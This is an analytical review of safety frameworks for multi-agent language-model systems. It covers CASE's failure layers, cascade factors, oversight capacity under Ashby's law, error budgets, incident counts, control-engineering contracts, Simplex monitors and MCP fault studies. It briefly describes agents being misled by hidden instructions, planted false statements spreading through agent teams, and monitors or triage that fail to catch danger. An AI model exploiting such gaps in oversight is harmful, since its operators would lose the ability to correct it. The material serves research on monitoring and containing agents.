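CASE's layers differ from the hospital robot's. Its single-agent layer covers the model, the program that executes the model's tool calls, and the limits on the model's permissions. In the robot, those limits belonged to governance. CASE's last two layers both cover governance. These differences will matter when Telukunta and colleagues count failures by layer.

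### Pairs of agents and cascades of errors

Testing each agent alone is not enough, according to CASE, because a group's risk also includes terms for interactions:

$$R_{\text{group}} = \sum_i R_i + \sum_{i\neq j}\varphi(i,j) + \text{terms for larger groups}$$

Here $R_i$ is the risk from agent $i$ alone, and $\varphi(i,j)$ is the risk that arises because agents $i$ and $j$ share memory, tools or messages. Since $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, going from 10 agents to 100 increases the number of pairs 110-fold, from 45 to 4,950.

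Most of those pairs may never interact. If 99 agents exchange messages only with one orchestrator, there are 99 direct links, although a shared memory could connect all the agents again. A term can also be negative, because an agent that catches another's mistakes lowers the risk. The equation shows what tests of single agents leave out, but it can't produce a number until someone measures the terms, which Telukunta and colleagues concede is hard in a running system.

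The cascade factor $k$ is easier to work with. It is the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers. If $k$ is constant and below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

With $k = 0.8$, each initial failure leads to five failures on average, including itself. With $k = 0.95$ it leads to 20, so small changes in $k$ have a large effect near 1. When $k$ is above 1, each step adds more failures on average than the one before. With $k = 1.2$, the total averages 32 after ten steps. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) points out that real cascades still end, because the number of agents, the amount of text they can take in and the depth of the task are limited.

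A factor above 1 is also easy to overlook in testing. If the number of new failures that each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2, about 69% of cascades stop by chance. An engineer who starts three cascades has roughly a one in three chance of seeing all three stop.

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that create other agents, counting only those that inherit the authority to act. If each authorised agent creates four helpers on average and one in five of them receives that authority, the factor is 0.8 and the total number of authorised agents averages five. The other helpers can search and draft without adding to that total. A company can therefore limit this growth by restricting permissions, without limiting how many agents it runs.

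Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured something close to $k$ by following a planted false statement through teams of language-model agents. They estimated the chance per round that an agent adopts the statement from a colleague whose messages it reads, and the chance that it later drops it. In decentralised teams these were 37% and 2.5%. At those rates, in a team of three who all read one another, the expected number of agents holding the false statement at first grows by a factor of about 1.7 per round:

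$$1 - 0.025 + 2 \times 0.37 \approx 1.7$$

In all four team structures, the chance of recovery was at most 2.5% per round, and the statement eventually spread to 82% to 100% of the agents. Recovery probably depends heavily on the task, since a third of Pitre and colleagues' debates with a wrong majority still ended with the right answer.

### Oversight capacity and error budgets

For human supervision, CASE relies on a law that the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in the 1950s, the law of requisite variety. A regulator can keep a system within bounds only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it meets. Telukunta and colleagues turn this into a condition that has to hold at the busiest moment:

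$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

$V_{\text{agents}}$ is the variety of the agents' behaviour, $V_{\text{human}}$ is what people can handle unaided, and $G$ is the gain from tools such as automatic triage and summaries. Variety has no stated unit here. If it means workload, then in an invented example, two supervisors can each decide 15 unusual cases an hour while the agents produce 1,500. Software must settle or merge 49 of every 50 cases, so $G$ is 50. Waymo's remote staff faced this kind of shortfall during the San Francisco blackout. In Ashby's sense, variety means the number of different situations and responses. A supervisor who can only press "approve" or "stop" cannot correct a wrong dose, even with one case an hour.

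Oversight can be poor even when $G$ is high, because triage software that wrongly discards the one dangerous case reduces the workload just as much as software that discards a harmless one.

The paper also writes the law in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

$$H(O) \ge H(A) - H(A \mid O)$$

$H(O)$ is the entropy of the oversight, $H(A)$ is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, and $H(A \mid O)$ is the entropy of that behaviour once the oversight's response is known. This inequality holds for any two variables, so it can't be used to distinguish good oversight from bad. Only the version with $G$ can be violated. A supervisor who approves everything satisfies the version without $G$, because $H(O)$ is zero and $H(A \mid O)$ equals $H(A)$, which reduces the condition to $0 \ge 0$.

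The fleet layer uses an error budget, an idea taken from companies that run large websites. In the standard case, from Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a service that must answer 99.9% of requests properly and receives a million in four weeks may fail 1,000 times. CASE applies this to decisions, and counts policy breaches, cost overruns and actions based on invented facts as errors. The agents' autonomy depends on how much of the budget is left.

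Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 decisions a month with a target of 99% correct, which allows 500 errors. While more than half of this error budget remains, the agents issue refunds without approval. Below half, a person approves the large refunds, and once the budget runs out, a person approves all of them. Only errors that someone notices count against the budget, and unless the company weights errors by severity, a deleted database counts the same as a wrong refund. The rule also sends more cases to supervisors just when the agents are making more mistakes, so following it can break the condition on oversight.

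### Why faster deployment can outrun oversight

Telukunta and colleagues conclude that these conditions create what they call the zero-touch deployment paradox. Once a company automates the release of new agents, it can add them as fast as its departments request them, but its supervisors' capacity stays the same.

In the invented example, suppose that 100 agents produced the 1,500 cases an hour and the company now runs 200. If cases grow in proportion to the number of agents, there are now 3,000 an hour and $G$ has to rise to 100. If they grow in proportion to the number of pairs of agents, there are about 6,000 and $G$ has to rise to 200. At the old gain of 50, half of the cases go unexamined in the first scenario and three quarters in the second. The company relied on a capacity that nobody had promised, as Waymo did with its remote staff. Telukunta and colleagues report that oversight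 became the limiting factor on platforms they ran themselves, though they give no figures. The effect should be weaker where new agents do routine work and share nothing with the old ones.

The CASE paper also describes a possible accident that combines failures that had occurred separately. An agent in an IT department mistakes a harmless login anomaly for a stolen password and records this in a memory that other agents read. Those agents lock accounts and quarantine devices. The staff receive thousands of tickets, each plausible on its own, while the dashboards show every agent as healthy.

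The first error may be a component fault. The lockouts resulted from a mismatch, because the other agents relied on the memory to contain confirmed facts, but nothing required it to. Any one of several repairs might have prevented the accident, for example rechecking uncertain classifications, labeling each memory entry with its source, or setting an alarm on the number of lockouts.

### One set of incidents, two counts

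To test the framework, Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 documented failures. Of these, 35 came from the public AI Incident Database, 26 from company reports and researchers' disclosures, and one from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The researchers included a failure only if the system planned and used tools over several steps and the report described how the system failed. They left out physical robots, single wrong answers and attacks tried only on benchmarks, but kept attacks that had been demonstrated by researchers on real products.

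Each incident's primary layer is the earliest layer, starting from the single agent, that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly. Any other layers that contributed are secondary labels.

| Layer | Incidents with this primary layer | Incidents involving it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
| Group of agents | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Human supervision | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
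| Fleet operations | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

The single-agent layer dominates the first count, but in the second, 51 of the 62 incidents (82%) involve more than one layer. The average incident involves 2.6 layers.

The first result comes largely from the rule for choosing the primary layer. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database by mistake. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, a human approval step would have caught it, and an automatic rollback would have undone it. CASE counts permissions under the single agent, which comes first in the order, so that layer becomes primary and the other two become secondary. Reversing the order, with the same incidents and labels, would make 49 of the 62 primarily failures of fleet operations, assuming every contributing layer could have stopped its incident.

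Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They predicted that group interaction or human supervision would be the primary layer in a material share of incidents, and they report that the prediction was not supported. They rest their argument on the second count instead, but it has the same weakness as Leveson's STAMP, because an investigator can nearly always find a missing safeguard. To show that a missing safeguard contributed to an incident, one would need to know how often the same safeguard is missing where nothing went wrong. Their survey of deployments found little evidence of such safeguards anywhere, so many incidents would show these gaps even if the gaps had played no part.

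Neither count separates component faults from mismatches. The 52 incidents cannot all be attributed to weak models, since the single-agent layer also includes permissions and spending limits. The 51 in the other count are not necessarily mismatches, because an incident can involve three layers when three safeguards each fail to meet their own specifications. The coding also depends on a judgment about what would have prevented each failure, and nobody reran the incidents to check that judgment.

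### How reliable the labels are

Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the features of each incident from the source text, and a program applied the coding rule. Claude's results from two differently worded prompts agreed at a kappa of 0.83. When GPT-5.6-terra repeated the work with the first prompt, kappa fell to 0.643, with 32 disagreements over 363 candidate incidents. Most of these were about whether a system acted independently enough to count as an agent, so the lower kappa reflects disagreement about which incidents belong in the collection more than disagreement about their layers. The first author settled every disagreement, and this second check enlarged the collection from 50 incidents to 62.

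The two models agreed much less on the secondary labels. Their average overlap, the number of layers both models named divided by the number either named, was 0.173. For example, if one model names supervision and fleet operations while the other names fleet operations and the group, the overlap is one third. The figure of 51 depends only on whether some second layer was involved, and the models may have agreed on that more often. But the separate shares, such as 69% for human supervision, depend on which layer it was.

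The paper also gives 36 of 52 as 69% in some places and 68% in others, and the share of multi-layer incidents as 82% but once as 83%. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

The choice of incidents matters more. The most frequent mechanisms in the single-agent layer were all deliberate attacks, such as instructions hidden in text that the agent reads. An attacker looks for a weak point, so a collection full of attacks shows where systems can be broken rather than how they usually fail. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, sorted 487 records by how they became public:

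| Kind of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of all the records, but that share mostly reflects the mix of sources. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and excluding them raises the share with harm from 24% to 31%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against estimating failure rates from such collections. Nobody knows how many agents ran without incident, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. The same warning applies to the 62 incidents in CASE.

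*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) drew on partly the same archive but found far more incidents because it used different inclusion rules. It collected 695 from the AI Incident Database and a second repository. The paper included chatbots with little autonomy, provided that the failure arose between the system and the people who used or encountered it. Two people independently screened a sample of 50 candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. A random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over contained 23 more incidents, which suggests that it missed over 200.

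CASE excludes robots, which removes some of the best-documented failures between layers, including the Tempe crash. But the exclusion may not be complete. One of CASE's examples for the group layer, a "remote-confirmation request backlog", sounds very much like the San Francisco blackout.

### The surveys of 22 tools and 35 deployments

Telukunta and colleagues also checked whether companies can buy the controls that CASE calls for. They read the public documentation of 22 tools for running agents, and rated a tool "full" on a layer if it described at least one of the layer's mechanisms in operational detail. Half of the tools received a full rating for the single agent, 36% for human supervision and 41% for fleet operations. No tool received a full rating for groups of agents, and only three received a partial rating there.

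That zero depends on what counts as a group mechanism. LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft AutoGen, all tools for building teams of agents, received "none" for the group layer. CASE counts ways to monitor and contain what a group does, such as a map of all the connections or limits on shared memory. Deciding which agent does what does not count. The survey therefore suggests a shortage of group monitoring rather than of coordination software. It is also based on what companies describe, and their tools may do more or less than that.

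The third study scored 35 companies' deployments from 0 to 1 on each layer, using case studies, engineering blogs, talks and job advertisements. The averages were 0.25 for the single agent, 0 for groups, 0.23 for supervision and 0.24 for fleet operations. The overall score gives extra weight to the weakest layer:

$$M = 0.6 \times \text{lowest score} + 0.4 \times \text{average score}$$

Of the 35 deployments, 28 scored 0 for groups and 0.25 for everything else. These scores average 0.1875, so $M$ is 0.075, below the 0.25 needed for the first of four levels above zero. All 35 deployments were at level zero. A plain average would also have left at least those 28 below 0.25, so the weighting is not the main reason.

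The scoring rule has more influence, since it treats anything a company has not published as absent. Few companies have a reason to publish how they contain errors that spread between agents. Because all 35 deployments scored zero, Telukunta and colleagues calculate that fewer than 8.6% of comparable deployments have any group mechanism. This calculation assumes that the 35 are a random sample and that unpublished mechanisms do not exist, so it is better evidence of how rarely companies disclose such mechanisms than of how rarely they have them. They also accept that the tool and deployment surveys may reflect the same fact. If few companies run large groups of agents, there is little demand for tools to monitor them.

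### Eleven layers instead of four

CASE's layers start at the agent and go up, while *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) starts with the hardware. Its eleven layers are hardware, power, system software, AI frameworks, models, data, applications, execution, monitoring, learning and the AI agent. The top layer covers planning, goal alignment and coordination among agents, which CASE divides between the single agent and the group.

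The two schemes can therefore disagree about how many layers an incident involves. These two incidents are invented, and the labels are one reasonable reading:

| Incident | CASE | Lin and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty sensor leads an agent's model to a wrong prediction, which a dashboard shows to staff | One: single agent | Three: data, models, applications |
| An agent misunderstands its goal, and a second agent acts on its message | Two: single agent, group | One: AI agent |

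CASE's results depend more on some layer boundaries than on others. Merging human supervision and fleet operations into a single governance layer would reduce the number of incidents coded to more than one layer only from 51 to 49. But if the single agent and the group shared a layer, as they do in Lin and Zhang's framework, Telukunta and colleagues could no longer report that groups of agents lack controls, which they consider their central finding.

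Lin and Zhang give no count of incidents to compare with the 62 in CASE. Their examples of failures that spread between layers, such as bidding agents in an energy market that overload the power grid, are illustrations. They also surveyed audiences at two conferences in 2025, asking which of 47 reliability issues people had considered before. Most people chose fewer than 20. The survey shows which issues engineers and managers think about, but not where systems fail.

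*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) accepts that some causes belong in more than one category. For instance, an agent's reward function is part of the system but also encodes a goal from the agent's task. The paper proposes using whichever category best helps to identify a repair. This is sensible for an engineer fixing one system, but two investigators with different repairs in mind will report different category totals for the same incidents.

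## Designs from control engineering: contracts between levels and safe fallbacks

Investigators who sort incidents by layer often have to guess what each layer was supposed to do. Control engineers try to write this down before a system runs, and they add simple fallbacks for parts they can't fully check. Robot builders needed such methods early because a slow planner and a fast motor controller have to operate the same robot.

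### Layered robots with and without a central planner

Until the mid-1980s, most researchers built mobile robots as a chain in which sensors fed a model of the world, a planner turned the model into a plan, and the robot carried out the plan. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two weaknesses. The world could change while the planner was working, and if one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong situation, so researchers sometimes had to chase it to press its emergency stop button.

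*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot built from layers of behaviour, with no central planner. The lowest layer moves the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places. A higher layer can read a lower layer's data and temporarily replace some of its messages, but the lower layer keeps running. If the higher layer is late, the robot still avoids obstacles. The robot moved around for several hours without a collision, although people near it were careful to walk slowly.

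One of its failures was partly a mismatch between layers. Faulty sonar readings sometimes led the exploring layer to choose a goal behind a wall. The robot then drove towards the wall until the attraction to the goal and the repulsion from the obstacle almost cancelled out. The avoidance module was designed to ignore trivial movements, so it sent no command, and the path planner kept waiting for the robot to arrive. Brooks had included a module that detected when the robot had been idle for a few seconds and started a new search, which ended the standstill without any improvement to the sonar.

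This design was hard to extend, because higher layers reached into the inner workings of lower ones. Critics quoted by Gat said that even a small change to a low-level behaviour meant redesigning the whole controller. Herbert, a later robot of this type, was meant to collect soda cans, but Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a mistake.

By the early 1990s, at least three research groups had independently arrived at a design with three layers. Gat distinguishes the layers by what they store:

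| Layer | Job | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall | As little as possible, and only briefly |
| Sequencer | Chooses the controller's next behaviour and responds to failures | What has happened so far |
| Deliberator | Makes plans and does other slow computations | Predictions about the future |

Gat accepts that controllers will fail and asks that they detect their own failures so that the layers above can recover. Gat's robot Alfred divided the work of avoiding obstacles in a similar way. When an obstacle stood directly ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side and left the choice to the sequencer. Alfred was the only robot to complete a coffee-delivery event at a 1993 competition, and one person had written its contest code in three days.

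The three layers solved the problem of combining slow plans with fast reactions, but Gat derived the guidelines from experience rather than theory. The guidelines don't specify how far a controller can deviate from its plan, or how old a plan can be, before the combination becomes unsafe.

### Two sound parts and an unsafe vehicle

Contracts put numbers on these limits. Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024), in *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks*, compare a contract to a component's data sheet. Formally, it is a pair $(a, g)$ of an assumption and a guarantee, and a component meets it if

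$$a \to g$$

which means that $g$ holds whenever $a$ does. If the assumption is false, the component meets its contract whatever it does. Contracts let suppliers develop their parts independently, one of the reasons for using them that Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, list.

In an invented example, a planner guarantees that its path leaves 0.5 metres between the side of a vehicle and any obstacle. The controller assumes a speed of at most 10 metres per second and guarantees that the vehicle strays less than 0.3 metres from the path. The planner then commands a speed of 15 metres per second, at which the vehicle can stray 0.7 metres from the path.

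| Speed | Planned clearance | Largest error | Clearance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.5 m | Under 0.3 m | More than 0.2 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | None: the path can be off by 0.2 m too much |

The planner's specification covers the path but does not limit the speed, and the controller's specification guarantees nothing above 10 metres per second. Above that speed, the vehicle can hit something even though both components meet their specifications.

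Engineers can find this mismatch before the vehicle moves by combining the two contracts. Incer and colleagues give the standard rule, in which $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not":

$$\text{assumption: } (a_1 \wedge a_2) \vee (a_1 \wedge \neg g_1) \vee (a_2 \wedge \neg g_2)$$

$$\text{guarantee: } (a_1 \to g_1) \wedge (a_2 \to g_2)$$

The last two terms of the assumption describe a part that breaks its own contract. Correctly built parts never do this, so both assumptions must hold. In the example, the only remaining requirement is that the speed is at most 10 metres per second. Nothing outside the vehicle can ensure this, because the planner sets the speed, and the planner's contract doesn't mention speed.

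This check is stricter than a substitution test. Suppose engineers install a better controller that stays within 0.3 metres at up to 15 metres per second. Its contract refines the old one, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less, so the new controller can replace the old one in any system that relied on the old contract. Reruns at 15 metres per second would now succeed, and the old controller would look like the faulty part. The planner's and controller's contracts would still not fit together, because the planner could command 20 metres per second.

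A shared speed limit fixes the interface between the planner and the controller. If the planner also guarantees a speed of at most 10 metres per second, the controller's assumption always holds and more than 0.2 metres of clearance remains. The limit slows travel, so 100 metres take 10 seconds instead of 6.7.

Alternatively, the controller can reject any plan that is too fast and signal the planner. The vehicle then needs a fallback while it waits for a new plan. Suppose it is travelling at 10 metres per second with 20 metres of its last accepted path left, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 10 metres, so the controller can wait one second for a new plan before it has to brake. If the planner guarantees a slower plan within half a second, the vehicle never needs to stop. Without such a guarantee, the vehicle may stop in traffic, as Waymo's cars did while they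 waited for remote staff.

*Pacti* (2023) presents software that helps engineers calculate the contract of a whole system, or the contract that a missing part, such as the speed limiter in the paper's example, would have to meet. The calculation can only connect variables identified as the same in the contracts. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) points out that the variables' names have to match as well as their types, so a planner's "speed" would not connect to a controller's "velocity".

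### A contract for the delay

Delays between layers can break a design in the same way that speed can. Incer and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright. A planner repeatedly computed a path to the upright position, and a faster controller followed it. The controller relied on each new path starting close to the pendulum's actual state.

That assumption holds if several errors together stay below the gap that the controller tolerates. In simplified form:

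$$\text{tracking error} + \text{jump between plans} + \text{delay} \times \text{speed} + \text{clock error} \le \text{tolerated gap}$$

In an invented example, a small robot moves at 60 centimetres per second. The tracking error is 3 centimetres, the jump is 2 and the clock error adds 1. A delay of 0.05 seconds adds another 3, which brings the total to 9 centimetres, within the tolerated gap of 10. If the delay doubles, the total rises to 12 and the assumption fails, although the planner and the controller have not changed.

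The simulated pendulum stayed within its limits when all the conditions held, but exceeded them when the researchers delayed each plan by twice the planner's shortest cycle. Incer and colleagues note that some delay is always present because planning takes time, and that designers often ignore it. The test used only one simulated pendulum, so it doesn't show how often such delays cause failures in real machines.

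The researchers also wrote a separate contract for timing, which required the network to deliver data within a set time. A late message is therefore a component fault, and one team is responsible for preventing it. In a system whose designers never mentioned delay, a late message between two parts that each work correctly would be a mismatch.

### How much room a planner should leave

In the vehicle example, someone had to know the controller's error before choosing the clearance. Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024), in *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, build a general theory on this dependence. They start with the problem of designing one controller to reach the goal, obey every safety limit and handle the full physics of the machine. This is usually too hard to solve, so they divide it among three layers. A slow decision layer chooses places to visit, a planner draws a path through them,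 and a feedback controller follows the path, often making more than a thousand corrections a second.

To separate the layers, Matni and colleagues give each one its own copy of the robot's position. If the copies had to agree exactly, the layers would still form one big problem. They therefore let the copies differ, and the planner leaves enough room for the difference. In their example, a robot must keep both coordinates between -1 and 1, and its controller can keep the error in each below 0.05. If the planned coordinate $r$ stays between -0.95 and 0.95, the actual coordinate $x$ stays within the limits:

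$$|x| \le |r| + |x-r| \le 0.95 + 0.05 = 1$$

The planner can also use a simplified model of the machine below it. It might treat a wheeled robot as a point that can move in any direction, although the real robot has to turn first. For one four-legged robot, the planner described the robot's state with 10 numbers instead of the full 36. A simpler model makes planning faster, but the controller has to make up for whatever the model leaves out.

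One of their theorems states when this is safe. Suppose the planner never commands the robot to approach an obstacle faster than $\alpha$ times its distance from it. The controller shrinks the difference between the commanded and the actual velocity exponentially, at a rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\alpha$, the robot never hits the obstacle as long as its starting distance $d_0$ satisfies

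$$d_0 \ge \frac{M e_0}{\lambda - \alpha}$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial velocity error and $M$ allows for a temporary increase in that error. With $M = 1$, an initial error of 2 metres per second, $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the robot needs half a metre. With a more aggressive planner, $\alpha = 4$, it needs 2 metres. With $\alpha = 6$, the theorem gives no guarantee at any distance, because the planner's commands can change faster than the controller can follow.

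Engineers can replace the machine without changing the planner, as long as the new machine follows commands quickly enough. Experimenters used the same rule for safe velocities on a drone and a four-legged robot, which move in very different ways.

Matni and colleagues also report an experiment in which the four-legged robot ANYmal walked across stepping stones. With the safety limit in both the planner and the controller, it never missed a stone in 140 steps. It missed five times with the limit only in the controller and six times with the limit only in the planner. If each version took 140 steps and all three were equally likely to miss, all 11 misses would fall in the two single-limit versions only about 1% of the time. The planner can choose a better step in advance, and the controller can correct movements that the planner's simple model did not predict.

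The theory still leaves the designer to decide how many layers a system should have and what information they should exchange. Its basic derivation also ignores random disturbances and errors in the model of the machine. Matni and colleagues suggest combining the theory with contracts to handle disturbances.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

All these guarantees require a bound on the controller's error, which is difficult to establish for a large neural network. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers use a controller they can't verify. It pairs the untrusted controller with a simpler one that they have verified, and a monitor selects which one runs the system. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which the system checks its safety while it operates.

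The monitor must act before the system is in danger. At each check, it determines which states the untrusted controller could put the system in before the next check. The untrusted controller may continue only if the fallback could recover from all of those states.

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed $v$. The fallback brakes at $b$, the untrusted controller can accelerate by at most $c$, and the monitor checks every $T$ seconds. The distance to the wall must then be at least

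$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}cT^2 + \frac{(v+cT)^2}{2b}$$

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle may cover before the next check, and the third is its stopping distance from the speed it may have reached by then. At 10 metres per second, with $b = 5$, $c = 2$ and a check every half second, this comes to

$$5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 \text{ metres}$$

A monitor set to switch at 10 metres, the distance needed to brake from 10 metres per second, can switch too late. A vehicle travelling at that speed could be 10.1 metres away at one check, then 4.85 metres away at the next and need 12.1 metres to stop.

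Uber's car in Tempe handed over control far too late by this standard, because its alert sounded only when the operator could no longer prevent the collision. A Simplex monitor might not have done better, because if it had relied on the same path predictions, it would have had no reason to switch until the software placed the woman partly in the car's lane. Simplex protects against bad decisions by the untrusted controller, but not against errors in the information both controllers use.

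A gentler option is a safety filter, which Matni and colleagues use to enforce the limit on approach speed. It changes an unsafe command only as much as necessary. If a planner's command would take the robot too close to an obstacle, the filter can alter the robot's direction slightly and let it continue, whereas a simple fallback would stop it. The filter needs a mathematical description of how each command changes the distance to danger.

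### Ten layers for AI alignment

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) proposes extending control theory to whole AI systems, including language models. Its Alignment Control Stack has ten layers. The first four are hardware, system software, AI frameworks and model architecture. The next three cover training, the model's behaviour and its internal workings. The last three cover preferences and safety, groups of agents, and society. Each layer would give the one above a bound on its own behaviour, such as a set of states it can't leave or a maximum probability of error.

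In a car, for example, the controller can promise an error below 0.3 metres. Perrier illustrates a similar link between training and behaviour with a toy model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t \qquad\qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the model's parameters, $u_t$ for a training update and $y_t$ for a measure of behaviour, such as toxicity. The terms $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise, and $c$ is a fixed list of weights. For linear systems like this one, standard control theory gives the best way to estimate the parameters from the measure and to correct them.

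The toy model is a weak basis for guarantees about a language model. It treats toxicity as a weighted sum of the parameters, but the toxicity of a real answer also depends on the question and on complicated interactions between parameters. The correction formula also leaves out the parameters' target values, so it would change even parameters that were already correct.

Perrier expects the objection that language models are too complex for such methods and replies that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. In robotics they can, because engineers also bound how far the simple model can differ from the machine, like the 0.05 in the robot's coordinates. Perrier gives no such bound on how far the toy model can differ from a real language model.

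### Contracts and fallbacks for language-model agents

Some properties of an agent are as easy to measure as a vehicle's speed. A program can count tool calls, add up spending, time a reply or check which files an agent has changed, so a contract can limit all of these. But other layers often rely on properties that are much harder to measure. In the forecast about the Buffalo Bills, the last agent needed an analysis with real evidence. A contract could demand evidence, but another model or a person would have to judge whether the analysis contained any, and that judge would also make mistakes.

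Engineers can allow for mistakes by stating a contract as a probability, as *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) does. Suppose a research agent supplies real evidence in 99% of cases and a checking agent works correctly in 98%. Both do their jobs in at least 97% of cases, even if their errors are related:

$$1 - 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.97$$

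These rates hold only for inputs like those engineers measured them on. In the Hi-LeWM robot, the planner's search found movements for which its predictor was unusually wrong. An agent that rewrites an answer until a checker approves it may similarly find wrong answers that the checker tends to approve, and the 98% would no longer apply.

Fallbacks transfer most easily when an agent's work is reversible. For instance, an agent might update 10,000 customer records and then email every customer about the change. If it works on a copy of the database, a simple program can discard the copy at any time, and nobody has to verify the agent first. Once the emails are sent, restoring the database no longer undoes the harm. The monitor must therefore make its last check before the first email, just as the vehicle's monitor must act before the stopping distance exceeds the distance to the wall.

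For many tasks, however, nobody has defined a safe state, and stopping can do harm. Waymo's stationary cars delayed an ambulance, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts between systems may leave some customers in neither. Waiting can also be harmful. In an example from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a personal assistant can usually wait to summarise messages from a child's school, but not if one of them reports that the child is on the way to hospital.

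Giving up is a reasonable fallback when an unfinished task harms nobody, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. But in one of those tests, the command for giving up didn't work. Under Simplex, engineers would have had to verify that command before running the model.

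## Interfaces and checks between language-model agents

Engineers writing contracts for language-model agents need to know which assumptions fail in existing software. Bug reports are a good source because they usually record both the failure and its repair. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 bug reports and code changes from 40 open-source agent projects and analysed a sample of 385 by hand.

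### Where agent software breaks

The sample contained 34 types of fault in four groups. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerned infrastructure, such as failed installations and poor error handling, which also trouble ordinary software. Another 86 concerned the agent's reasoning and control, 67 its inputs and memory, and 62 its tools. Four root causes accounted for about three quarters of the 361 faults in the paper's table of causes:

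| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data in a form that the next part doesn't expect | 28.0% | In Haystack, a function returned an empty value and crashed the part that used it |
| Changes in outside software | 21.9% | CrewAI could not be installed on Windows because it needed a library that doesn't run there |
| Inconsistent records of the agent's state | 14.1% | In Letta, different steps recorded the state with different fields |
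| Changes in how a model is called | 11.6% | AutoGen used a timeout setting that OpenAI's updated client no longer supported |

Shah and colleagues conclude that failures often begin where parts that change independently must stay compatible. The AutoGen case fits what Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. The Haystack case could be a component fault or a mismatch, depending on whether the function was allowed to return an empty value.

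The sample probably overstates the role of interfaces in code. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, which mainly connect other components. The sample is also skewed towards defects that someone could find and repair, so it would miss many well-formed but wrong answers. Only six faults involved coordinating simultaneous work, yet one of the 145 developers who answered a survey about the results wrote that "the biggest problems come from coordination between agents".

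To study how faults spread, the researchers looked for rules linking labels that often occur together. Inconsistent state was the cause in half of the 24 reports of odd agent behaviour, compared with 14% of all faults, so a developer who sees such behaviour has a good reason to check the state first. Other rules are true almost by definition, such as the link between failed installations and changes in outside software. Each report had only one fault, one symptom and one cause, so the rules show which labels occur together but not how an error spreads from one component to the next.

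### Protocols fix the form of a message

A program can catch many format errors by checking each message against an agreed schema. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how agents find and call tools. A server lists its tools and the inputs they accept, and the agent's software sends requests in a fixed format. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) covers messages between agents, including how agents identify themselves and describe their abilities.

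Neither protocol ensures that both sides understand a message the same way. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask which Springfield, but the protocols have no built-in step for asking. The researchers compared 18 protocols and found that most handled delivery and format increasingly well but offered little support for clarifying a request or verifying its meaning. Developers have to add these steps in prompts and connecting code, which makes systems harder to maintain and combine.

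An older standard, FIPA-ACL, let agents specify the vocabulary used in each message, as *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out. Few developers adopted such standards, partly because formal vocabularies took a lot of work to maintain.

Servers also break the protocols they are meant to follow. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, confirmed 833 faults in a search of 473 projects. Some servers accept a setting and then ignore it. For example, a server might accept an operator's 30-second time limit but keep its ten-minute default. Every message is valid, but the layer above relies on a 30-second limit that isn't in effect. This is a component fault because the server doesn't apply a setting it accepted.

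On average, the 55 server developers who answered a survey had encountered 20 of the study's 27 kinds of fault. A separate survey in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) confirmed that all of that paper's MCP-specific fault categories occur in practice. Neither result shows how often a call to a server fails.

### Handing over the original request

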